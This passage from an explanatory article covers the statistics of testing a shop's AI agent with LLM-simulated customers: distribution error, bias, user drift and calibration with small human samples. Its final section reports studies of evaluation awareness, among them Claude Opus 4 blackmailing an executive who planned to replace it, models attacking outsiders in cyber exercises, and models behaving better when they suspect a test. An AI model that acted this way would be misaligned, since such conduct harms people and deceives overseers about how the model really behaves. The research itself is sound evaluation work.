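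The simulated and real populations have identical averages, but the simulation contains none of the 200 customers who hate the policy, and they are the ones who will contact the support desk.

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, measures this kind of error. It is the smallest average number of steps that people would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Here, 20% of the simulated customers would have to move from 3 down to 1, and another 20% from 3 up to 5. Each of them moves two steps, so the distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 steps per customer. On a scale with equal steps, we can get the same result from the shares of people who chose each answer or a lower one:

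W = Σ<sub>k</sub> |F(k) − G(k)|

For real customers, these cumulative shares are 20%, 35%, 55% and 80% for answers 1 to 4. For simulated customers, they are 0%, 15%, 75% and 100%. Each of the four gaps is 20 percentage points, or 0.2, so they again add up to 0.8.

Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, measured this distance on questions from five large public surveys. When they simply prompted three fairly small LLMs, the average distance from the real answers was between 0.81 and 0.95. A small random sample of real respondents was only 0.135 away, so a researcher who could afford that sample would have done much better to use it instead of the LLMs.

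The largest of the three LLMs was further from the real answers than the smallest, so a larger LLM did not help by itself. More detailed descriptions of the people seem to help. In the revision by Park and colleagues, people simulated from demographics were on average 0.31 steps away from the real distribution, and the standard deviation of their answers was 70% of the real one. Using both interviews and earlier survey answers reduced the distance to 0.16 and raised the standard deviation to 87% of the real one.

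An LLM could lose the spread of answers if it predicts the most likely answer for each person. Suppose 60% of customers prefer e-mail to telephone, and nothing in their profiles shows which ones. Such an LLM will predict e-mail every time, so it will be right about 60% of individuals but predict that nobody prefers the telephone. An LLM that predicts e-mail at random 60% of the time will get the population right, but only 52% of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Predicting individuals is usually harder than predicting the distribution, but a simulation that does better at one can do worse at the other.

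### What "85% as accurate" means

Park and colleagues tested their twins on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. In the original version, the twins gave the same answer as the real person 68.85% of the time. But the participants gave the same answer as before only 81.25% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later. The researchers therefore divided one figure by the other:

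68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

The twins' normalised accuracy was 85%, meaning they matched people's answers 85% as often as the people matched their own when asked again. They still gave the wrong answer to about 31 questions in every 100.

The division is reasonable, because a twin can't be expected to predict answers that a person gives almost at random. But 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because a very simple method also scores well. In the revised version, always giving the most common answer to a question was right 59.3% of the time, and people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. A rule that uses no information about the individual therefore has a normalised accuracy of about 75%. The interview twins' raw accuracy was 69.4%, halfway between that rule and people's own consistency. The LLM with only demographics reached 60.4%, only 1.1 points above the rule.

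People's own consistency isn't a strict upper limit on a simulation's accuracy either. Someone who says yes four times in five, independently each time, will agree with herself only 68% of the time. A simulation that always says yes will match her answer 80% of the time, which gives it a normalised accuracy of 118%.

Twins were also much better at predicting opinions than decisions about money. Participants played five economic games, such as dividing a sum with a stranger, and the researchers scaled all choices from 0 to 1. In the revision, the average error was 0.28 for twins built from interviews and 0.29 for twins built from interviews and surveys. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice also gave an error of 0.28, while people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The twins tended to choose the most profitable option more than people did, and describing the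 person in more detail did not correct this. The shop mainly wants to know what its customers will do, so twins may be less useful to it than their accuracy on opinions suggests.

### Exaggerated differences between groups

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested whether these results carry over from one survey to another. They applied the same method to ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, with data from 63 countries. Four LLMs, the strongest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered as people with given demographic profiles. The baseline was a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with similar demographics.

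No LLM predicted individuals' answers better than the table. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best LLM tied with it. On the World Values Survey, the table was right about 39% of the time, and the LLMs were 11 to 22 percentage points worse. Yet when the researchers asked the LLMs for the probability of each answer, most of them came fairly close to the overall distributions in both surveys. A researcher who checked only the distributions would have missed how poorly the LLMs predicted individuals.

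The simulated answers also depended far more on demographics than real people's answers do. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap between groups was more than twice the real one in both surveys, and the most extreme group was the wrong one in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. The more capable LLMs were no better in this respect.

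A simulated population can therefore vary too little within each group and too much between groups, if everyone in a group gives that group's typical answer. Suppose 55% of the shop's older customers prefer the telephone and 45% of its younger ones do. An LLM that has every older customer choose the telephone and every younger one choose e-mail will predict a gap of 100 points instead of 10. If the two groups are the same size, it will still get the overall split right.

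*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its LLM simulation predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly in 84.3% of cases, against 76.8% for a statistical model that used demographics. But an LLM that doubles the size of every difference will still get every direction right, so this result is compatible with the exaggeration that Chen and colleagues found. Interviews seem to reduce the exaggeration without removing it. In the revision by Park and colleagues, the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 for real people, 0.57 when the LLM had only demographics, and 0.38 when it had interviews and surveys.

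### Do simulated people react as real people do?

The most demanding check is whether a simulation predicts what changes when the situation changes. In an experiment, researchers randomly give people one of two versions of a message and measure the difference in average response, called the treatment effect. The shop is asking about a treatment effect when it wants to know whether a new apology makes customers more willing to accept a refusal.

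In the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. In the published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, which covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. This comparison is probably the best argument for the method, since a business without data would otherwise rely on its staff's guesses.

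A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted effects are the right size, because doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the newspaper taz, puts the overestimate at about a factor of two and reports that human forecasters made the same mistake. The number of participants a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so if the shop uses the simulation to plan a real test and expects twice the real effect, it will recruit only a quarter of the people it needs.

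Too little variation among simulated users can cause some of this inflation. Researchers often report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a new returns policy raises the average rating by 0.3 steps among both real and simulated customers. With the standard deviations in the table above, d is 0.3 / 1.41 = 0.21 for real customers and 0.3 / 0.62 = 0.48 for simulated ones. The simulated effect looks more than twice as large only because the simulated customers' ratings vary less.

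Park and colleagues also compared effects in five experiments. In the original version, the same four experiments showed a statistically significant effect in people and in interview twins, and the effect sizes correlated at 0.98. But that correlation is largely due to one experiment, whose human effect was more than ten times as large as any other. The correlation among the other four is about 0.75. In the revision, the simulated effects were typically 8.2 times too large with demographics and 4.9 times too large with interviews and surveys.

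A simulation can also find effects that don't exist. According to Hullman and colleagues, Cui and colleagues (2025) simulated 156 published studies and reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the LLM, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people became significant in the simulation. Suppose the shop uses a simulator with both of these rates to test 100 ideas, 20 of which work. The simulator will show effects for about 16 of the ideas that work and 66 of those that don't. Only about one in five of these effects will be real, which is no better than choosing ideas at random. This is a worst case, since both rates are maximums and some of the original studies may have missed real effects.

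Simulations may be even worse at predicting how reactions differ between groups of people. *The AI interviewer* cites what appears to be an earlier version of the same research, in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects across 154 experiments but only 47% of the interactions. An example of an interaction is an apology that reassures new customers but irritates regular ones.

### User drift

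The simulated effect can also be wrong because the two versions of the test end up with different simulated people in them. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, calls this user drift. In its example, an LLM plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The LLM may start to write like a serious athlete if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, or like someone less active if the coach speaks more generally. If the man is happier with the second coach, that may be because the LLM is now playing someone easier to please, even though the prompt describes the same man both times.

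In a real experiment, people have their traits before the researcher randomly assigns them to a coach. An LLM fills in the missing traits as it writes, using everything in the conversation so far. It learned from text in which people choose their coaches, so a technical coach is evidence of an athletic client. Let L be the profile in the prompt, x the traits it leaves open, a the treatment and Y the outcome. A randomised experiment averages over the same people for every treatment, but a simulation averages over people who depend on the treatment:

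Experiment: Σ<sub>x</sub> E[Y | a, x, L] × P(x | L)

Simulation: Σ<sub>x</sub> E[Y | a, x, L] × P(x | a, L)

For this reason, Lin and colleagues argue that researchers should treat a simulated experiment as an observational study, like a comparison of patients who chose their own treatments.

Suppose our shop compares an agent that quotes the refund rules in detail with one that explains them simply. Regular customers accept the answer 80% of the time and new ones 50%, whichever agent they get. Half the real customers are regulars, so both agents would get 65%. But detailed rules make the LLM write like a regular customer more often:

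| | Simulated customers who are regulars | Accept the answer in simulation | Accept the answer in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed agent | 70% | 71% | 65% |
| Simple agent | 30% | 59% | 65% |

The simulation shows a 12-point difference between two equally good agents, and running more conversations would only make the shop more confident in this false result.

To detect drift, Lin and colleagues propose asking the simulated users about something the treatment could not have changed, which statisticians call a negative control outcome. The shop could ask each simulated customer, after the conversation, whether they had ordered before. The researchers then calculate the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two groups' shares for each answer. With 70% of one group and 30% of the other saying yes, the distance is 0.5 × (|0.7 − 0.3| + |0.3 − 0.7|)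 = 0.4. Without drift, it should be close to zero, though chance keeps it slightly higher in any finite sample. The shop could find out how much is due to chance by running the same agent twice.

The researchers tried this with six LLMs. In one test, an agent spoke either well or badly of a book, and the simulated user then said how likely they were to read it. In separate branches of the conversation, the researchers asked the user about their race, citizenship and politics, and whether they had heard of the book. They found substantial drift in most of the LLMs. In some cases, answers to demographic questions drifted little while answers to a question closer to the topic drifted more.

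The researchers try to reduce this drift by adding the missing traits to the profile. They ask the simulated users in both conditions for a trait, choose one of the answers at random, and give it to the user in both conditions of the next run. This often reduced drift, but in the survey test, adding ordinary demographics such as income and education at first increased it for some models. Traits closely related to the question worked better. With GPT-OSS-20B, the procedure made little difference in the conversations about books and films. The researchers had no human results for these experiments, so they could show that the two groups became more alike, but not that the estimated effects became more accurate.

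### Results the LLM may remember

An LLM may also pass a check because its training text included the results. If that text reported that a certain apology works, the LLM can reproduce the finding without predicting anything, and it may fail to predict how customers respond when a shop tries a new apology.

The obvious safeguard against memorised results is to test the model on studies that came out after its training ended. GPT-4's predictions still correlated strongly with the results of studies that nobody had published or posted online by then, so memory of those results can't explain its success. Some of the new studies may closely resemble older ones, but it is legitimate to predict a result from how similar studies turned out.

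Studies that fail to replicate can also help show whether an LLM is only repeating published findings. One of the five experiments in the study by Park and colleagues produced no significant effect among their participants, and the interview twins showed none either. An LLM that was only repeating the published finding would have shown an effect, as the LLM with demographics did, though this is only one experiment. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, which covers 125 countries, added three checks for memorisation and also tested whether altering the information in the prompt changed the answers. If an LLM is just recalling a country's published figure, its answer should hardly change.

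Memorisation is less of a concern for the failures that Chen and colleagues found. They acknowledge that the LLMs may have seen older survey data in training, but point out that this should make the overall distributions look better and would not explain why the LLMs predicted individuals badly.

### How far one successful check carries

Researchers disagree widely about how far a successful check generalises. Hullman and colleagues describe some who generalise only to small variations, such as a game with more rounds, and others who claim that a model can predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Some propose simulating people who can't be surveyed, including people in the past.

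The evidence favours the narrower view. The LLMs that predicted American attitudes about as well as a lookup table did much worse than the table on values around the world. Twins that predicted opinions fairly well did not beat a simple average at predicting choices in games with money. GPT-4 also predicted the results of survey experiments more accurately than those of 15 megastudies, which are large studies that test many treatments at once. It still predicted the megastudy results about as well as pooled expert forecasts did.

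A check of one version of a simulation may not even apply to another version. Chen and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of two Claude models' answers to the American questions. Park and colleagues report that when the models had only demographics, Claude Opus 5.5's answers varied less than real people's, while GPT-4o showed little of this shortfall. If the shop's supplier replaces the LLM, the shop has to repeat the check.

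Defenders of the method mostly accept that today's simulations have faults, but argue that researchers can reduce them. Jacy Reese Anthis, whose position paper with colleagues (2025) calls LLM simulations a promising research method, told Stanford University (2025) that another year of work could bring substantial improvements. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained LLMs on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and improved their predictions for studies outside the training data. Interviews and surveys roughly halved most of the distortions that Park and colleagues measured, but eliminated none of them. A simulator with half the error may still be too inaccurate for the shop's decision.

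How accurate the simulation has to be depends on what the shop does next. If the staff have 40 draft apologies and can test only five on real customers, they can use a simulation to choose the five, and a bad choice will waste little more than a test. Hullman and colleagues call this approach "simulate-then-validate". If the shop wants to skip the real test, it needs evidence that the simulator has predicted the size of similar effects among similar customers. It could get this by adjusting the simulator on some of its own past tests and checking how well it predicts the others. For a kind of change it has never tested, the shop will need at least a small sample of real customers, whose responses it can combine statistically with the simulated ones.

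## Can a small human sample correct a large simulated one?

A shop with a few hundred conversations with human customers and thousands with simulated ones can use the human conversations to measure the simulator's error, then subtract it from the simulated result. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration. They contrast it with two other ways of using simulated people. Researchers can treat simulated people as interchangeable with real people after a successful check on a related task, or use them only to decide what to study with real people.

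### Exploring and confirming

Deciding what to study is exploratory research, as when the shop picks which draft apologies to test on real customers. A simulated pilot can also reveal a confusing question before any participant sees it. But Hullman and colleagues warn that a simulated ranking of designs is less precise than it looks. In one set of simulated experiments on situations such as bargaining over a mug, the LLM correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

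In confirmatory research, a researcher tests a claim she fixed in advance and needs to know how often her method would mislead her. If she treats simulated people as interchangeable with real ones, she can know this only under two strong conditions, which Hullman and colleagues take from Ludwig and colleagues (2025). First, the LLM's training data must not include any of the situations she wants to generalise to. Second, replacing people's answers with the LLM's must not change the averages from which she calculates her result.

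High accuracy doesn't guarantee the second condition. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which an LLM's labels were right 90% of the time, but an analysis using them was off by about 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the errors are related to what the researcher is studying. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a substitute pass/fail score agrees with the true one in 90% of cases, the average can still be ten percentage points off in either direction. Two agents would have to differ by more than 20 points before the shop could be sure which was better.

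A researcher who could show that the second condition held would have little need for the simulation. Calibration avoids this problem because its guarantee holds even if the LLM is inaccurate.

### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Suppose the shop gives its agent 200 tasks twice, once with people and once with simulated users. The results, which are invented, look like this:

| | Success with simulated user | Failure with simulated user | Total |
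|---|---|---|---|
| Success with person | 111 | 9 | 120 |
| Failure with person | 39 | 41 | 80 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The agent succeeds 60% of the time with people and 75% of the time with simulated users, and the correlation between the two outcomes is about 0.5. The shop runs another 2,000 tasks with simulated users only, and the agent again succeeds in 75% of them.

Let H<sub>n</sub> and S<sub>n</sub> be the human and simulated success rates on the n = 200 shared tasks, and S<sub>N</sub> the simulated rate on the N = 2,000 further tasks. The basic estimate is the simulated average plus the mean difference between human and simulated outcomes on the shared tasks:

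Estimate = S<sub>N</sub> + (H<sub>n</sub> − S<sub>n</sub>) = 75% + (60% − 75%) = 60%

This removes the bias because S<sub>N</sub> and S<sub>n</sub> come from the same simulator on the same kinds of task. If the study were repeated many times with new tasks, the two would have the same average, so they would cancel out and leave the average of H<sub>n</sub>, which is the success rate with people. This holds even if the simulator overstates the success rate by 40 points.

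Survey statisticians have long known this formula as the difference estimator. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended the idea from averages to many other quantities, including medians and regression coefficients, using predictions from any machine-learning system.

The guarantee depends on how the shop collects the data. It has to draw the 200 tasks at random from the same population as the 2,000, and that population has to match the use the shop wants to predict. If one person does several tasks, the tasks aren't independent, and the usual margin of error will probably be too small. The shop also has to use the same LLM and the same kind of instructions for both sets. If it has adjusted the simulator to fit the 200 human conversations, it needs other human conversations to measure the error, because the simulator will look too accurate on those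 200.

Even then, the guarantee applies to the method over many repetitions, and any single estimate can be wrong. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) includes an artificial example with a true effect of 0.3. The human data alone give an estimate of 0.50, and one of the calibrated methods gives 0.18. Both 95% intervals contain the true value.

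### What the simulated tasks add

The human data alone already give an unbiased estimate of 60%, so the extra simulated tasks are useful only if they make it more precise. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. For a pass/fail outcome with success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), so with people alone we get:

Variance of human outcomes = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

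Standard error = √(0.24 / 200) = 0.0346, or about 3.5 percentage points

The basic estimate depends on the variance of the difference between human and simulated outcomes, which is smaller when they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks:

Variance of simulated outcomes = 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875

Covariance = 0.5 × √(0.24 × 0.1875) = 0.106

Variance of the difference = 0.24 + 0.1875 − 2 × 0.106 = 0.215

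Standard error = √(0.215 / 200 + 0.1875 / 2,000) = 0.034, or about 3.4 points

The 2,000 extra simulated conversations reduced the standard error by less than a tenth of a point. This is because the difference between the two outcomes varies nearly as much from task to task as the human outcome does, and the shop has only 200 tasks on which to measure it. If the correlation between the two outcomes were below about 0.49, the correction would make the estimate less precise than the human data alone.

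### Giving the simulation the right weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the simulated data a weight, λ:

Estimate = H<sub>n</sub> + λ × (S<sub>N</sub> − S<sub>n</sub>)

This starts from the human result and adjusts it if the 200 shared tasks seem easier or harder than the rest. For example, if the agent had succeeded in 77% of the 2,000 further tasks, the shared tasks were probably a little harder than average. A weight of 1 gives the basic estimate, 62%, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation and gives 60%. The best weight is:

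λ = covariance / [(1 + n/N) × variance of simulated outcomes] = 0.106 / (1.1 × 0.1875) = 0.51

With this weight, the estimate would be about 61%. If ρ is the correlation between human and simulated outcomes, the standard error becomes:

√[(0.24 / 200) × (1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N))] = √[0.0012 × (1 − 0.25 / 1.1)] = 0.0305, or 3.05 points

The expression in round brackets is 0.773, so the estimate is as precise as one from 200 / 0.773, or about 259, human tasks. The 95% margin of error falls from 6.8 points to 6.0.

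The same calculation with other correlations shows how much depends on them:

| Correlation | Standard error, basic correction | Standard error, weighted correction | Equivalent number of human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 points | 3.5 points | 200 |
| 0.3 | 4.0 points | 3.3 points | 218 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 points | 3.05 points | 259 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 points | 2.6 points | 361 |

With enough data, the weighted estimate is at least as precise as one from the human data alone, because a useless simulation gets a weight close to zero. But the shop has to estimate the weight from the same 200 tasks. Van Loon and Kanopka recommend calculating it on one half of the data and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves.

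The savings therefore depend on whether simulated users succeed and fail on the same tasks as people. A simulator whose success rate is 15 points too high can still be quite useful, but even one with the right average adds nothing if its failures are unrelated to people's. An error in the average does limit the correlation, though. If people succeed on 60% of tasks and simulated users on 75%, the correlation can't exceed 0.71, even if the simulated user succeeds on every task on which the person does. The 2,000 simulated tasks would then give the 200 human ones the precision of at most 367 human tasks.

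Chance also limits the correlation. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and a 30% chance on the rest. Even if a simulator reproduced those chances perfectly, its results would have a correlation of only 0.375 with the human results, because each conversation can succeed or fail by chance. The shop can raise the correlation to about 0.61 by running each task many times with simulated users and averaging the results. In this example, the 200 human tasks would then give an estimate as precise as one from about 303 human tasks alone, instead of 229.

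### Savings so far

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes treating human subjects as the gold standard and LLM predictions as "potentially informative observations", and shows how to divide a budget between the two. Adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas gave a result as precise as a study with at most 11,275 human decisions. If the formula above applies, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Hullman and colleagues also cite a study of two large surveys in which 100 human answers became worth at most 114.

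Better simulators and some changes to their instructions should help. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated users to be less polite reduced the gap for some of the groups where it was largest. But people's answers are partly unpredictable, so Hullman and colleagues expect limits even with better LLMs.

An LLM may also be used to score the conversations. Dorner and colleagues prove that if such a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, calibrating its scores against human-verified ones helps no more than doubling the number of human-verified scores would. In their experiments, the benefit was larger only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

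Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human data to correct the simulation might be just as satisfied using the human data alone. For our shop, the answer depends on prices. If a human task costs $5 and a simulated conversation 10 cents, the shop spends $220 on 2,200 simulated conversations to save $295 on 59 human tasks. The net saving of $75 hardly seems worth the trouble, but the simulation might be worthwhile if each human task took an hour of a nurse's time. The shop can estimate the correlation before it decides by running a pilot with both kinds of user.

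Calibration can also help estimate the difference between two versions of an agent, which is often what a developer needs to know. Van Loon and Kanopka's package can use predictions of how the same person would respond to each version, but it still needs human results for both. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) similarly uses LLM predictions to adjust for chance differences between the groups in a trial. If the shop randomly assigned real customers to two agents, it could predict how difficult each case would be from the customer's first message, and adjust for one agent happening to get harder cases.

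### When the human sample comes from the wrong place

Now suppose that half of the 200 shared tasks are parcel enquiries and half are refund disputes. The agent's success rates are:

| | With people | With simulated users | Simulator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel enquiries | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| Refund disputes | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| Average of the 200 tasks | 60% | 75% | 15 points |

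If 80% of real customers dispute refunds, the true success rate is 48%. Even if the 2,000 simulated tasks have the right mix and give a rate of 69%, the basic correction subtracts 15 points and gives 54%. The weighted version gives about 57%, which is further from the true rate because it relies more on the unrepresentative human sample. The shop could fix this by correcting each type of task separately, if it knows the types and has people try both types.

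A sample can also become unrepresentative when people drop out. If frustrated participants give up and the shop discards their conversations, it measures the simulator's error only for patient people. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration with this kind of dropout and with unrepresentative samples, using artificial and partly artificial ratings. In these tests, the confidence intervals from PPI++ often missed the true value.

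Their alternative uses two models. One predicts human ratings from the LLM's ratings and what is known about the person and the content. The other gives more weight to the kinds of people and content that are too rare in the human sample. The estimate is valid if either model is good enough, hence the term "doubly robust". But Guerdan and colleagues still have to assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content in the same way in both settings. If paid participants give up less easily than the shop's customers of the same age and background, the method can't detect the difference and will correct the simulation towards how paid participants behave, not how customers do.

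### When the agent or its users change

A correction measured on an old agent can make the estimate for a new agent worse. In the earlier example about missing order numbers, the simulated success rate was eight points too high for the old agent but only two points too high for the new one. If the shop subtracts eight points from the new agent's simulated rate of 88%, it gets 80%, which is further from the true rate of 86% than the uncorrected figure was.

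*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) analyses a related problem in simulators that receive a label describing a whole conversation, such as "the customer gives up". The label's implications for each message depend on the agent in the original conversations. The paper proves that when a different agent takes part, the resulting errors can multiply from turn to turn, even if the simulator reproduces the original conversations perfectly. If every turn contributes at least η to the variance, the total after T turns is at least (1 + η)<sup>T</sup> − 1. With η = 0.1, that is about 0.6 after five turns and 1.6 after ten.

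A change in the customers causes the same problem as a change in the agent. People may learn to write shorter messages, or start asking for a manager as soon as they realise they're talking to an AI. In either case, the shop needs a new random sample of human conversations to measure the error again.

### When the failure is too rare

If an agent invents a discount code in one conversation in 10,000, the 200 human tasks have only about a 2% chance of including one. If they include none, the estimated covariance is zero, so the simulated data get no weight. The estimated failure rate and its standard error, by the usual formula, are then both zero. But 200 conversations without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, or 150 invented codes a month at a desk that handles 10,000 enquiries a month. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the shop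 would need about 30,000 human conversations without a failure.

The shop can use its human tasks more efficiently by choosing them with known probabilities. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Egami and colleagues (2024) that allows this. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 simulated conversations contain an invented code. The shop can have people try all 20 of those tasks and a random 180 of the other 1,980, then count each of the 180 results 11 times in the calculation. It will learn more about whether people trigger the failures that simulated users do. But a failure that only real customers trigger will probably still be missing from both samples.

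## Does an AI system act differently when it takes a situation for a test?

Human testers can correct for unrealistic simulated customers, but not for an agent that behaves well only because it recognises the test. Suppose the shop pays people to ask its agent about a recalled kettle, and their questions sound as staged as the simulated ones. If the agent admits the recall to both groups but would hide it from a real customer, both tests will give the same wrong result. To rule this out, the shop would have to know whether its agent can recognise a test and whether doing so changes its behaviour.

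### Three ways to measure awareness

The simplest way to test whether a model can recognise a test is to show it a finished transcript and ask whether it comes from one. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, discuss an experiment by Needham and colleagues in which models did this better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues object that classifying transcripts is different from knowing that one is being tested. For example, a program can tell indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

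Models also mistake real conversations for tests. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as evaluations. They therefore prefer a measure called the realism win rate. A model sees one test transcript and one real one, and has to pick out the test. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the wrong one, so it would be 50% if the model could only guess. The result depends on which real conversations the researchers use. If those conversations are all routine, the model can pick the more dramatic transcript as the test.

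Researchers can also read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the rate of spontaneous remarks as a lower bound on awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The paper describes a model's ability to pick out tests when asked as probably closer to an upper bound.

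How often a model suspects a test during a task can differ greatly from how often it says so when asked afterwards. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report by the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether models would attack outsiders during a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it gave that answer 45% of the time. In some of those cases, the model may have suspected a test only because it was asked.

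The number of remarks can also change for reasons that have little to do with awareness. According to the web page *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more remarks than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic attributed mainly to the model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals differently.

A third method uses a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. Researchers record this activity for prompts from tests and from real use, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models it examined. This means that, given one prompt of each kind, the probe would rate the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*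 (2025) reports that this kind of evaluation awareness increased with model size across 15 models.

A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something else, such as tidier writing in tests. Researchers can look for an effect by changing the model's internal activity directly, which they call steering. If h is the activity at some point in the model and v is a direction associated with the idea of a test, they replace h with h + λv, where λ sets the strength, and see whether the behaviour changes. But v may also be associated with other ideas. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering one model towards sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming did.

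### Does awareness change conduct?

The best-known comparison comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Claude Opus 4 managed the e-mail of an invented company, where it read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers told it to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It stated that the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs, and it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those. It stated that it was in an evaluation in 64.8% of runs, and it blackmailed him in 6.5% of those.

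This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't decide which runs Claude would consider real. Claude may have been more likely to call the situation real when its reasoning was already heading towards blackmail. Anthropic also warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its action.

Comparing runs with and without the instruction provides better causal evidence. Without it, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs, or 96% when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's. With it, blackmail in the two groups above amounts to about 16% of all runs. Even if every run without a verdict had ended in blackmail, the total would be only 30%. So if nothing else in the prompt changed, raising the possibility of a test cut blackmail by about two thirds or more. Claude may have behaved better because it recognised the test, or because the instruction made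 it think more carefully about its situation.

*SayDo* (2026) found a similar correlation in models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the most obviously dangerous tasks could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. Suspecting a test also doesn't always make a model cautious. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation, guessed that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and went ahead with the pour.

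To separate cause from correlation, researchers have to change the model's awareness that it is being tested. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, argues that any claim about causal mechanisms should be supported by this kind of intervention. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes interventions on a model whose output contains a marker linked to evaluation. The marker became more frequent when the model's instructions said that it was in an evaluation, and almost disappeared when they said that it was not. Saying that the model was deployed had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Steering the model's internal activity worked less well than the written instructions. The experiment shows that such interventions can work, but it does not measure how much awareness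 affects behaviour in an ordinary product.

Anthropic has published more direct evidence about its own products. In its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, it states that reducing evaluation awareness increased misbehaviour, both for Claude Opus 4.8 and for the pair Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A shop whose agent runs on such a model should therefore expect its test results to be somewhat too favourable, though the size of the error may be quite different for parcels and refunds.

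Test awareness also makes it hard to tell whether new models are improving. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs, while its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. The researchers can't say how much of the improvement would remain if the models didn't suspect a test.

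Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish suspecting a test from simulation awareness, which is recognising that the surroundings aren't real. A test can understate the risk because a model may behave better than usual when it knows someone is judging its conduct. It can also overstate the risk, since a model that thinks its targets are imaginary may see no harm in attacking them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that the results it received were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but the 32% is a poor estimate of how often it would attack real people.

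### Is the model acting out a plot?

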